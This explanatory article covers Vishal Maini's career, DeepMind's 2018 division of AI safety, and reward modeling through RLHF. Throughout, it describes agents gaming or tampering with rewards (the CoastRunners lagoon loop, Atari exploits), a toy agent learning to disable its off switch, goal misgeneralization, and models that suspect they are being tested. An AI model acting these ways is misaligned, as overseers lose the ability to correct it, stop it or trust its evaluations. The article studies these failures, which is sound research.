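# Vishal Maini, DeepMind's reward modeling agenda and its 2018 framing of AI safety

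## Vishal Maini's career and "Machine Learning for Humans"

Vishal Maini is a venture capital investor in San Francisco who previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. He has a small place in the history of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, because of two texts he co-wrote with DeepMind colleagues in 2018. One was a blog post that divided technical AI safety into specification (stating what a system should do), robustness (keeping it safe under unfamiliar conditions, errors and attack) and assurance (understanding, monitoring and correcting it in operation). The other was a research paper. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training AI systems on goals learned from people's feedback, because goals that programmers write by hand often miss what people meant. Maini is the fifth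 of its six authors.

He came to this work from marketing. From 2013 to 2017 he worked at Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning to price credit and find borrowers, ending as head of growth. Those dates come from *Vishal Maini*, an undated directory profile, parts of which are in the first person and probably come from his own CV. The profile also lists him at DeepMind from 2018 to 2021, first as strategic communications manager and, from 2020, as co-lead of "AGI deployment strategy". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

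Accounts of the DeepMind years differ. Bloomberg News (2023), in *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm*, called him a former DeepMind researcher and reported that he had focused on safe and ethical AI there. His firm, Mythos Ventures, says its team led AGI deployment strategy research at DeepMind. NFX's *Investing Profile*, a directory entry for investors, lists the strategy job from 2018 to 2022 and also a communications job, without usable dates. These accounts are roughly consistent if he moved from communications into strategy research, which is different work from designing algorithms or running experiments. If the first profile has its dates right, he was still in communications when both 2018 texts came out. He may therefore have contributed more to their framing and writing than to their technical ideas, but that is a guess based on his job title.

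In 2019, Lucas Perry interviewed Jan Leike, the paper's first author, for the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, and thanked Maini for help with the questions. According to the directory profile, Maini was entrepreneur in residence at Convergent Research in 2022. Convergent Research is a non-profit founded in 2021. Its *About us* page says it sets up organizations to build scientific infrastructure that nobody else would supply. Maini founded Mythos Ventures in 2023.

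### The explainer of August 2017

Before the DeepMind work, Maini co-wrote *Machine Learning for Humans* (Maini and Sabri, 2017), a popular introduction to machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers pick up patterns from data without explicit rules. It went online on 19 August 2017. His co-author, Samer Sabri, was a former management consultant who had founded a small software company and was about to start a master's degree in computer science. They wrote most of the series on a ten-day trip around the United Kingdom, and they say one purpose was to firm up their own understanding. The series contains no original research.

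They wrote for technical people in a hurry, non-technical people willing to tolerate some technical material, and anyone who was simply curious. UC San Diego's *Incoming Grad Student Co-Authors Guide to "Machine Learning for Humans"* (2017), a news item from Sabri's new university, put the reading time at two or three hours. Part 1 gives reasons to care about AI. Part 2, in three instalments, covers supervised learning, in which the computer learns from examples that come with the right answers. Part 3 covers unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in data without such answers, and Part 4 covers neural networks, the layered models behind most recent progress. Part 5 covers reinforcement learning, and an appendix lists courses and books.

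"Machine Learning for Humans" uses plain English throughout, with some mathematics and pointers to code. A typical example is predicting someone's income, Y, from their years of higher education, X. Maini and Sabri write the relationship as Y = f(X) + ε, where ε is the noise that no model could predict, like the outcome of a coin flip. A programmer could supply f by hand, say a baseline income plus $5,000 for each year of study. A learning algorithm instead estimates f from people whose incomes are on record, then applies it to people whose incomes are missing. A handmade rule for income is merely crude, but one for pictures hardly works, since nobody can write if-then rules about pixel brightness that separate cats from everything else.

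In Part 1, they write that AI will shape the future "more powerfully than any other innovation this century". The evidence available in 2017 was narrower. A DeepMind program had matched or beaten people at Atari games, another had defeated a champion at Go, and an OpenAI program had won one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2 eight days before publication. For the broader claim, they rely on an older argument that a machine with general intelligence could do every intellectual task, including designing machines, so it could improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier. They quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the likely result an "intelligence explosion", and they allow that it might take many decades or a single day.

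They are careful about timing, citing a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, and adding that practitioners they had talked to gave answers from "a few years" to "never". These opinions date from 2017 and are no guide to the present. They are also firm that nobody can predict what follows once a machine can improve itself. They compare this to mice designing a human being, who would struggle to foresee what the human did next, or whether it would keep fetching them cheese.

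They conclude that superhuman AI could be among the best or the worst things ever to happen to humanity, and that much depends on specifying what such systems will "want" in a way that is friendly to people. They offer little argument for the self-improvement step. Good's passage leaves open how hard each round of improvement would be, and if the difficulty rises fast enough, the explosion will stall. But the worry about specification applies even without an explosion, because it arises for quite modest systems too, as the example in Part 5 helps to show. Part 1 also raises nearer problems as open questions, including AI that entrenches the biases in its data and the loss of purpose in a world without work.

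### A robot mouse in a maze

Maini and Sabri explain reinforcement learning using the example of a robot mouse in a maze. Cheese at the end is worth 1,000 points, water along the way is worth 10, and an electric shock subtracts 100. The mouse is the *agent*, a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. The *reward function* takes a situation and an action and returns a number of points. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action based on what it has seen so far, such as "at the second crossroads, go left". *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains the agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The mouse moves through the maze without being shown the route, and the training procedure shifts its behaviour toward whatever raised its point total.

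The standard formal version is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here, positions in the maze), the actions open in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 5 three steps away is worth 0.9³ × 5 now, about 3.6. The process is memoryless, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, so in this maze a policy needs only the mouse's position. The agent aims to maximize the sum of γᵗ × r(xₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t, where r is the reward function, xₜ the state and aₜ the action.

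One way to get there is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The mouse steps onto water, earns 10, and its estimate for that step rises to 5. If the same thing happens again, and the estimates for the square beyond are still 0, the estimate rises to 7.5. The step before that one earns nothing, but it leads to a square whose best action now has a value of 7.5, so its estimate goes from 0 to 3.75. In this way the value of a distant reward spreads back through the maze,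 one square at a time, until it reaches the entrance. Policy learning, the other approach in Part 5, skips the estimates and adjusts the mapping from states to actions directly, usually with a neural network.

A mouse that always took the best action it knew of might stay at three water sources near the maze's entrance and never find the cheese. In Part 5, the agent avoids this by taking a random action some of the time, perhaps 20% at first and less as it learns the maze.

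The reward function alone can keep the mouse at the water, though Maini and Sabri present this behaviour as a failure of exploration, which it often would be. Suppose that the water never runs out, the mouse can drink at every step, and the game ends at the cheese. With γ at 0.9, drinking forever is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100 points. Cheese 20 steps away, with nothing to collect on the way, is worth 0.9²⁰ × 1,000, or about 122, so a perfectly trained mouse goes for it. If the cheese is 30 steps away, its value drops to about 42, and the perfectly trained mouse stays at the water. More exploration won't change that, so a designer who wanted the mouse to solve mazes would need to change the rewards or the discount factor.

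### The value learning problem

Games usually supply most of the numbers needed to define a reward. DeepMind's Atari agent received the pixels on the screen and the score, which served as its reward. In their closing pages, Maini and Sabri ask what happens when RL is used outside games, taking a self-driving car as their example. "Getting safely to the destination" seems a reasonable first attempt at a reward, but it doesn't settle whether the car should hit five pedestrians or swerve and hit one. They add that the one may be a child, a gunman, or the next Einstein, and that swerving may destroy a valuable work of art. Someone has to decide how much each of these counts, and Maini and Sabri say the answer depends on your values.

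Maini and Sabri return here to the example of the cat. People cannot spell out what a cat looks like, but a machine can learn it from examples. Perhaps a machine could also learn how people judge right and wrong, which people cannot spell out either. They call this the "values learning problem" and suggest that few technical problems will ever matter more to humanity.

The analogy has some merit. People can often recognize what they cannot define, and learning from examples makes use of that ability. The analogy is weaker on whose judgment to learn. Almost everyone agrees on which photographs show cats, so the labels are consistent and easy to collect. The car case is hard because thoughtful people disagree about it, and collecting more labels will not resolve the disagreement. Maini and Sabri also offer no method beyond the phrase "in some way".

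In the 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues took up the narrower question of how to create agents that behave in accordance with their user's intentions, which largely leaves aside moral philosophy. They also proposed a method, which was to learn a reward function from interaction with the user and then train an agent on it with RL. Maini had thus written about the gap the paper was meant to fill more than a year before it appeared with him as a co-author. Others had written about it too, and the reading list in the 2017 appendix already had a section on AI safety that included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain.

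### Mythos Ventures and his views as an investor

Maini made his later public statements while raising and investing money. He told Bloomberg News in September 2023 that whenever he thought about space exploration, climate change or health care, he kept coming back to AI as the technology that would transform them all. He said it was the science-fiction future people had dreamed of, "but humans are still in the driver's seat". By then he had raised $14 million from more than four dozen investors and planned to invest $100,000 to $1 million in each startup.

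In the post announcing the fund, Mythos Ventures expects AI to exceed human performance on "virtually all cognitive tasks" in "the coming years", unless regulation stops it. In 2017, Maini and Sabri had reported other people's timelines and declined to choose among them. Mythos therefore looks for "AGI-proof" companies, whose business will not become predictably obsolete once every competitor has far more general AI systems. A start-up whose whole product is a task that today's AI does badly would fail this test, because the next generation may do that task unaided.

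The test is demanding, and the first investments show that it is hard to apply. Monumental Labs carves stone with robots, and a more capable chatbot at least cannot copy a factory. ValueBase estimates the value of real estate, with a land value tax in mind. Elicit makes an AI research assistant, which seems much more exposed to competition from general AI systems, since they should be good at reading papers and reasoning about them. Mythos may have had reasons to think that Elicit would keep an edge, but the announcement does not give them.

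The firm's other watchword is "prosocial" technology, by which it means products that bring outsize benefits to humanity or make civilization more resilient to global catastrophe. It compares advanced AI to nuclear and biological weapons because all of them can cause large-scale loss of life, which it says could happen if someone weaponizes the technology or deploys it unsafely. Unsafe deployment has no close parallel in a bomb, which does not pursue a badly written goal. Mythos promises to include risk analysis when it vets companies and to encourage safety protocols across the industry, but it does not name a risk that would make it turn down an investment.

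An investor has a commercial interest in nearly all of this. The more powerful people expect AI to become, the easier it is to raise a fund for AI companies, and if people expect general systems to wipe out ordinary start-ups, a fund can attract investors by claiming to know which ones will survive. The safety commitments may also help to attract founders and backers who care about safety. But in 2017, before Maini had an AI fund to promote, he and Sabri wrote that superhuman AI could turn out to be among the worst things ever to happen to humanity. They were worried then that it would be difficult to specify such systems' goals, whereas the Mythos post discusses weapons and unsafe deployment. The confident forecast about capabilities, which helps the business most, is also new.

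## Specification, robustness and assurance: DeepMind's 2018 division of AI safety

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues opened DeepMind's safety research blog with a post called "Building safe artificial intelligence". They expected their views to change, but thought that specification, robustness and assurance were broad enough to organize current and future research, including the blog's later posts. Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems*, an undated trade-press summary, reports that they compared AI to a rocket, saying that everyone aboard stands to benefit but the builders have to design for safety from the start.

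### The boat in the lagoon

Ortega and Maini introduced specification with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found he could not eat. They used the story to pose the question "how do we state what we want?" To make the question precise, they distinguished three kinds of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designers wish for. The *design specification* is what they build the system to pursue, such as a particular reward function. The *revealed specification* is what the system's behaviour shows it pursuing.

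The boat-racing game CoastRunners shows how the ideal, design and revealed specifications can differ. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that OpenAI had trained on the game with RL. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, which is the ideal specification. The design specification was the game's score, which OpenAI used as the reward on the assumption that it would reflect the racing. However, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.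 The revealed specification was therefore to collect points and ignore the race.

The failure lies between the ideal specification and the design specification. The designers rewarded points, and the boat scored more of them than people do, so its behaviour closely matched the design. Better training would not have helped and might have brought the boat to the lagoon sooner. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), writing for DeepMind, explained the case as a problem of reward shaping, which means giving an agent points for intermediate steps so that it does not have to find the finish line by luck. In CoastRunners, the points for hitting targets changed which policy was best.

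Shaping does not have to create such a loop. Suppose the boat earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from position s to position s′, where Φ is the distance along the course. Ten metres forward earns 10 and ten metres back loses 10. A circuit of the lagoon ends where it began, so its rewards add up to 0 no matter how often the boat goes around, while finishing a 1,000-metre course earns 1,000. But a gap between ideal and design remains, because this reward has no term for fires or collisions. A boat that rammed its way to the finish would score as well as one that finished cleanly.

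A system's behaviour can also differ from its design. If OpenAI had rewarded finishing the race and the boat had kept running aground because the agent had too little training, the fault would have been in the learning rather than the reward, and more training would have been a sensible remedy.

### Robustness

Ortega and Maini's robustness category covers problems that can arise even when the objective is right, including distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration.

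Distributional shift means that conditions in use differ from those in training, as when a self-driving car that learned on dry roads meets snow. An adversarial input is one that somebody designs to cause a failure, such as a stop sign with stickers that a human driver would ignore but that make the car's vision system misread the sign. The distinction matters for testing because a car that reads 99.9% of ordinary signs correctly may have an acceptable accident rate, but an attacker who finds one reliable bad pattern can make it fail every time. Unsafe exploration comes from learning by trial and error. The robot mouse in "Machine Learning for Humans" could take a random action 20% of the time without hurting anyone, but a car that explored at the same rate and made ten steering decisions a second would make about two of them at random every second.

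Ortega and Maini described two ways to respond. Prevention tries to avoid the failure, say by training the car on snowy roads or by making it slow down when its vision system has low confidence. Recovery deals with the failures that happen anyway. It includes self-stabilization, in which a system returns to a safe state after a disturbance, and graceful degradation, in which its performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. A car that loses a camera, for instance, might pull over. No designer can list every condition in advance, so prevention alone is not enough. But recovery works only if the system or its operator first notices that something is wrong.

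### Assurance and the off switch

Ortega and Maini divided assurance into monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring means inspecting a system, either by hand or with automated tools, to analyse and predict its behaviour. It includes interpretability, the attempt to make a system's decisions understandable enough for people to judge them. Enforcement means controlling and restricting what the system can do, and it includes interruptibility, the ability to stop it.

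An agent can learn to avoid its off switch. Suppose the robot mouse from the earlier example earns 1,000 points for reaching the cheese at the end of the maze, with no discounting. On the direct path, an operator stops the mouse half the time, ending the run with no points. A button in a side passage disables the stop. The direct path is worth an average of 0.5 × 1,000, or 500 points, while the detour to the button is worth the full 1,000, so training will push the mouse toward the button. This doesn't require the mouse to fear death, only that being stopped prevents it from collecting the reward.

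A designer could give the mouse 1,000 points whenever the operator stops it, so that both routes earn the same and disabling the stop gains nothing. But if this reward were larger than the reward for the cheese, the mouse would do best by getting itself stopped, and outside a toy maze nobody knows exactly what an agent would have earned had it continued. Penalizing the mouse for pressing the button works only until it finds another way to avoid being stopped.

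### Where the boundaries blur

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, listed five problems related to accidents. Three of them fit under specification in DeepMind's 2018 division. Harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its reward, came from a wrong objective, while scalable oversight arose where the right objective was impractical to check often. The other two, unsafe exploration and distributional shift, could occur even with a good objective and fit under robustness. Assurance has no clear counterpart in the 2016 list, although scalable oversight also involves people watching a system, mainly to train it.

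In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and other DeepMind researchers built small grid games for testing agents and divided them into specification and robustness problems. Each game has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers want. A game poses a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are the same. One game, much like the maze above, has an off switch and a button that disables it. The paper classed this game as a specification problem because the reward did not reflect the designers' wish that the agent leave the button alone.

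Ortega and Maini moved interruptibility from specification to assurance. Both placements are defensible, because specification and robustness describe causes of failure, while assurance describes what people do about failures, whatever the cause. The mouse heads for the button because of its reward, which is a specification problem, and the operator loses control as a result, which is an assurance problem. Because the categories overlap, the 2018 division lacks the exact rule of the year before, but it has a place for work such as interpretability, which does not belong to any single cause. The gridworlds paper had already argued, in a passage quoted by Analytics India Magazine, that tests needed supplementing with interpretability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), neither of which yet existed for deep RL.

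Goal misgeneralization is harder to place. Google DeepMind (2022) used the term for cases in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong goal. This can happen even when the training specification is correct. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it learned to follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, despite the negative reward.

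The gridworlds rule makes this a robustness problem, because the reward matched what the designers wanted and the agent went wrong when conditions changed. But the usual robustness measures are a poor fit. The agent did not become unstable or clumsy, so there was nothing to trigger a recovery, and in training "follow the expert" and "visit the spheres in order" produced the same behaviour. The 2018 vocabulary describes the result well as a gap between the design and revealed specifications. It is less useful for finding the gap early, because the revealed specification depends on the conditions in which the agent is observed. Researchers would have to vary those conditions before release, as they did with the misleading partner, or use interpretability to work out which goal the agent had learned. Goal misgeneralization therefore belongs to all three areas, and a team that used the division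 to allocate work could easily leave it to someone else.

### Who used the division

Safety engineers noticed the new terms within two months. Rob Alexander, who works on high-integrity systems at the University of York, passed on "revealed" and "ideal" specification to a system safety mailing list in a message titled *AI and safety* (Alexander, 2018). He added that the mismatch between them was not special to machine learning or even to software. In the same thread, Peter Bernard Ladkin complained that a list of features then under discussion as "AI safety" had no stated connection to harm, the usual concern of safety. His complaint also applies to DeepMind's division of AI safety, under which CoastRunners is a clear specification failure even though it hurt nobody.

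The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought the division to policymakers. CSET groups the problems under robustness, assurance and specification on its page for the overview that opens its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, without naming a source. In the series' brief on specification, Tim Rudner and Helen Toner (2021) define ideal, design and revealed specification much as DeepMind had. They thank Maini for feedback, but they do not identify DeepMind as the source of the terms, and none of their 16 endnotes cites the 2018 post.

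Rudner and Toner also partly answer Ladkin's complaint, with cases in which people could lose out. Amazon trained a tool to rate job applicants using the résumés of people it had previously hired. The company wanted the tool to favor strong candidates, but built it to favor candidates who resembled past hires. The tool marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". It is unclear how far Amazon used it in practice. The same three terms apply to this case as readily as they do to the boat example. Rudner and Toner caution, however, that a close match between ideal and revealed specification is not enough for safety, since a system's designer may be malicious or indifferent to harm.

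By 2025 DeepMind was using a different map for severe risks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, grouped risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, because these call for different remedies:

| Risk area | What happens |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend |
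| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among many people, organizations or systems, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented it |

Misuse is the clearest addition. A model that helps a hacker attack a power grid may be doing just what its user wants, under familiar conditions. The 2018 areas cover parts of the defence, such as resistance to adversarial inputs and restrictions on what a system can do, but they do not single out the user as the source of danger. Mistakes, by contrast, include much of what Ortega and Maini called robustness. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from their scope, arguing that ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them much less likely. They also present their scheme more modestly, writing that it "is not a categorization" because the areas overlap and leave things out.

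The 2025 paper also makes the boundary depend on what the system knows, in a very broad sense of "know", a question that hardly arose for the CoastRunners boat. In the companion post *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) name both specification gaming (CoastRunners is a standard example) and goal misgeneralization as ways misalignment can arise. This groups two problems that the 2018 division tends to separate. The grouping makes sense if the aim is to guard against a system with the wrong goal, whatever the cause, but an engineer who has to remove the goal still needs to know whether the reward was at fault.

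Of the 2018 areas, assurance has best retained its role. Shah and colleagues plan for the possibility that training fails to produce an aligned model and propose monitoring and access controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider. They also warn that using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal may teach the model to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it.

### Models that suspect a test

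Some models now consider whether they are in a test, a difficulty for assurance that did not arise with CoastRunners. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines advanced models before release. Its researchers measure *monitorability*, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is close to what Ortega and Maini meant by monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

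AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in a pre-release test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, its revealed specification in the laboratory may differ from the one it shows in use.

The 96% figure does not establish that it does, because a model can consider the possibility and carry on as before. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of transcripts, signals inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether the change made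 the model look better or worse.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that it is not obvious whether agents behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use, where the agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. What a model thinks a test is for may therefore matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, but this requires records of real use, which a lab does not have when it is deciding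 whether to release a model.

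## Reward modeling: learning the goal from human feedback

Two months after the blog post on specification, robustness and assurance, Leike and colleagues proposed a general approach to specification problems. They called the task of creating agents that behave as their user intends the *agent alignment problem*. Whether a policy solves it depends on the user as well as the environment, so circling the CoastRunners lagoon would be fine for a user who only wanted points.

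They also wanted agents to find solutions that people would not expect. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo turned a game in its favour with move 37, which no human would have recommended. An agent that only copied people would not have played it. But an agent free to find such moves can also find unwanted ways to score, such as the lagoon. Leike and colleagues proposed to teach the agent what to achieve and let it work out how.

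### The training loop

The "what" goes into a *reward model*, a reward function that a neural network learns from the user's feedback. The "how" is ordinary RL, with the reward model supplying the rewards. Leike and colleagues left the form of the feedback open. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already built a version in which people compare video clips one or two seconds long. Training repeats four steps:

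1. The agent acts in its environment, and the reward model assigns a reward to each step.
2. An RL algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to collect more of this predicted reward.
3. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and marks which clip in each pair is better, or that they are equally good.
4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

The split is useful because human attention is scarcer than agent experience. With the reward model supplying the rest, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took five hours of labour, which Christiano and colleagues priced at $36, compared with $25 for computing. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour. A reward function for a backflip is hard to write, and few people could demonstrate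 the move with that body, but anyone can see which of two attempts is closer to a backflip.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison contains no numbers, so the reward model needs a rule that connects its rewards to people's choices. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the probability of someone preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) ÷ (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip A. Dividing through by exp(R(A)) gives 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), so only the difference between the sums matters. If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same result. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

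Training then penalizes the model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, as predicted, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B. Suppose training could move the two sums directly, with a step size of 0.5. A label for B would take A from 2 to 1.63 and B from 1 to 1.37, and the predicted chance of preferring A would drop from 73% to 57%. A label for A would have moved each sum by only 0.13, because the model already gave A a 73% chance. In a real network, the same label also shifts the predicted rewards of similar-looking clips. A few thousand labels can therefore cover millions of steps, but a mistaken label can also distort the rewards of clips that no one labeled.

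People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which changes the prediction from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. No prediction can then exceed 95%, and one mistaken label on an obvious pair has little effect on the model.

### Assumption 1 and the existence proof

The whole approach depends on what Leike and colleagues called Assumption 1: "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They gave two reasons to believe it. Most people manage to learn what others want, and machine learning copes well with other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, if it has enough labelled examples. (A second assumption, that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it, matters most for harder tasks.)

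The cat analogy, which Maini and Sabri had also used, is weaker here than it looks. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a thousand is excellent, because nobody is looking for the photographs it gets wrong. But if a reward model overrates one situation in a thousand, and the RL agent can reach that situation, training will push the agent toward it. "Sufficiently high" accuracy may therefore be much higher than an ordinary test would suggest.

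Leike and colleagues also offered a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids problems such as harmful side effects. The reward function gives the agent a reward every few steps if its history so far is in H, and nothing otherwise. As long as H is not empty, an agent that maximizes this reward perfectly will keep its history in H.

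The proof shows that some reward function can express what a user wants. It doesn't help find one, because its reward function has to check whether a history is in H, and nobody can write down that check. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that a real reward model may be too small to represent the function, need too many labels to learn it, or generalize wrongly from the labels it has, and that a real agent will not maximize the reward perfectly. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, for example, the reward model received only the last four observations, so it could not penalize an earlier event that had left no trace on the screen.

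### Five challenges

Leike and colleagues named five challenges for scaling up reward modeling and suggested remedies for each, without promising that any of them would work.

The *amount of feedback* needed may be unaffordable. If a reward model can estimate its own uncertainty, people could give feedback only on the cases where it would improve the model most. Annotating existing material could also help. DeepMind's researchers estimated that paying people to annotate every feature-length film on the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million.

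The *feedback distribution* is a problem because a reward model is reliable only in situations like those it learned from, but the agent also needs guidance in new ones. The main remedies are to keep collecting feedback as the agent changes (*online feedback*) and to hand unfamiliar cases to a person. The second remedy requires good uncertainty estimates, which deep learning did not provide for unfamiliar inputs in 2018.

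*Unacceptable outcomes* are those an agent must avoid without ever trying them, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. People could give feedback on hypothetical events, and an agent that plans ahead with a model of its environment could reject a bad plan before acting on it. Leike and colleagues also proposed blocking some actions outright, which rules them out however much reward they would bring. With only a 100-point penalty for sending an abusive email, an agent would still send it if that led to something worth 150 points.

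The *reward-result gap* appears when the reward model is right but the agent still behaves as if it were pursuing something else, perhaps because it explored too little or training stalled. Designers might adapt the reward to the agent's weaknesses, for example by steering it away from unsafe states early. Adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause failures and training on them, might also help.

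Leike and colleagues divided *reward hacking*, the exploitation of loopholes in the reward, into two forms. In *reward gaming*, the reward function gives high reward to bad behaviour and the agent exploits this, as a student might pad an essay because the marker likes length. In *reward tampering*, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, as a student might alter a mark in the register. The agent could tamper with the user's feedback, the program code or the memory that stores the reward.

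Developers can address gaming by improving the reward model through online feedback and adversarial training. To prevent tampering, they can secure the software or build an agent that judges its plans by its current reward model, and so has nothing to gain from changing it. Leike and colleagues thought gaming was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, but they considered the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived. In one example, a flaw in Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which could in theory let an agent write its own score.

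### Nine Atari games

Leike and colleagues took much of their evidence on reward gaming from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In that study, agents learned nine Atari games without seeing the score. Each agent began by imitating recordings of a human player, then trained on a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a program made the comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher hidden score. In the others, human contractors made them. The method beat imitation alone in seven games and the human players in two, Pong and Enduro.

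Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This gave no significant improvement in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their predicted reward climbed while their real score fell. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

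With online feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw such exploits only temporarily, because new labels marked an exploit as bad once it became common. This is good evidence for online feedback, but most of it comes from an annotator that could read the true score and so could not be fooled.

Human annotators did less well. Their reward models matched the true score closely in Enduro, and over longer stretches of play in Q\*bert and Hero, but not in Breakout, Pong or Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, which the game does not penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent was sometimes rewarded for dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit on the restart. Comparisons also lose the size of the difference in reward, because 10 against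 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100.

In Hero, the reward model agreed well with the true score over long stretches, but a new agent could still exploit the model once it was frozen. Ibarz and colleagues measured the agreement using the play of an agent that had already trained successfully. The new agent went to other places in the game, and could also exploit small errors in the timing of rewards. Leike and colleagues suggested checking a reward model against the user's feedback as one way to establish trust in it, but the Hero result suggests that a model can pass such a check and still have loopholes.

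### From games to language models

Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021, according to *24*, a podcast interview with him (Filan, 2023). The next year he was among the OpenAI researchers who used reward modeling to train language models to follow instructions. The method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs little change for text. The language model is the agent, people compare two answers to the same request, and the reward model typically gives each whole answer one score. The preference formula applies to the difference between the scores.

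Reward modeling still has its old weakness. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains, developers train a reward model to predict preferences accurately, but their goal is a good policy, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other. *HARVE* (2026) tests for this with 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair has a sound answer and a "hacked" one that matches it in length, structure and tone but contains one planted flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat. A reward model that prefers the hacked answer would train a language model to write that way.

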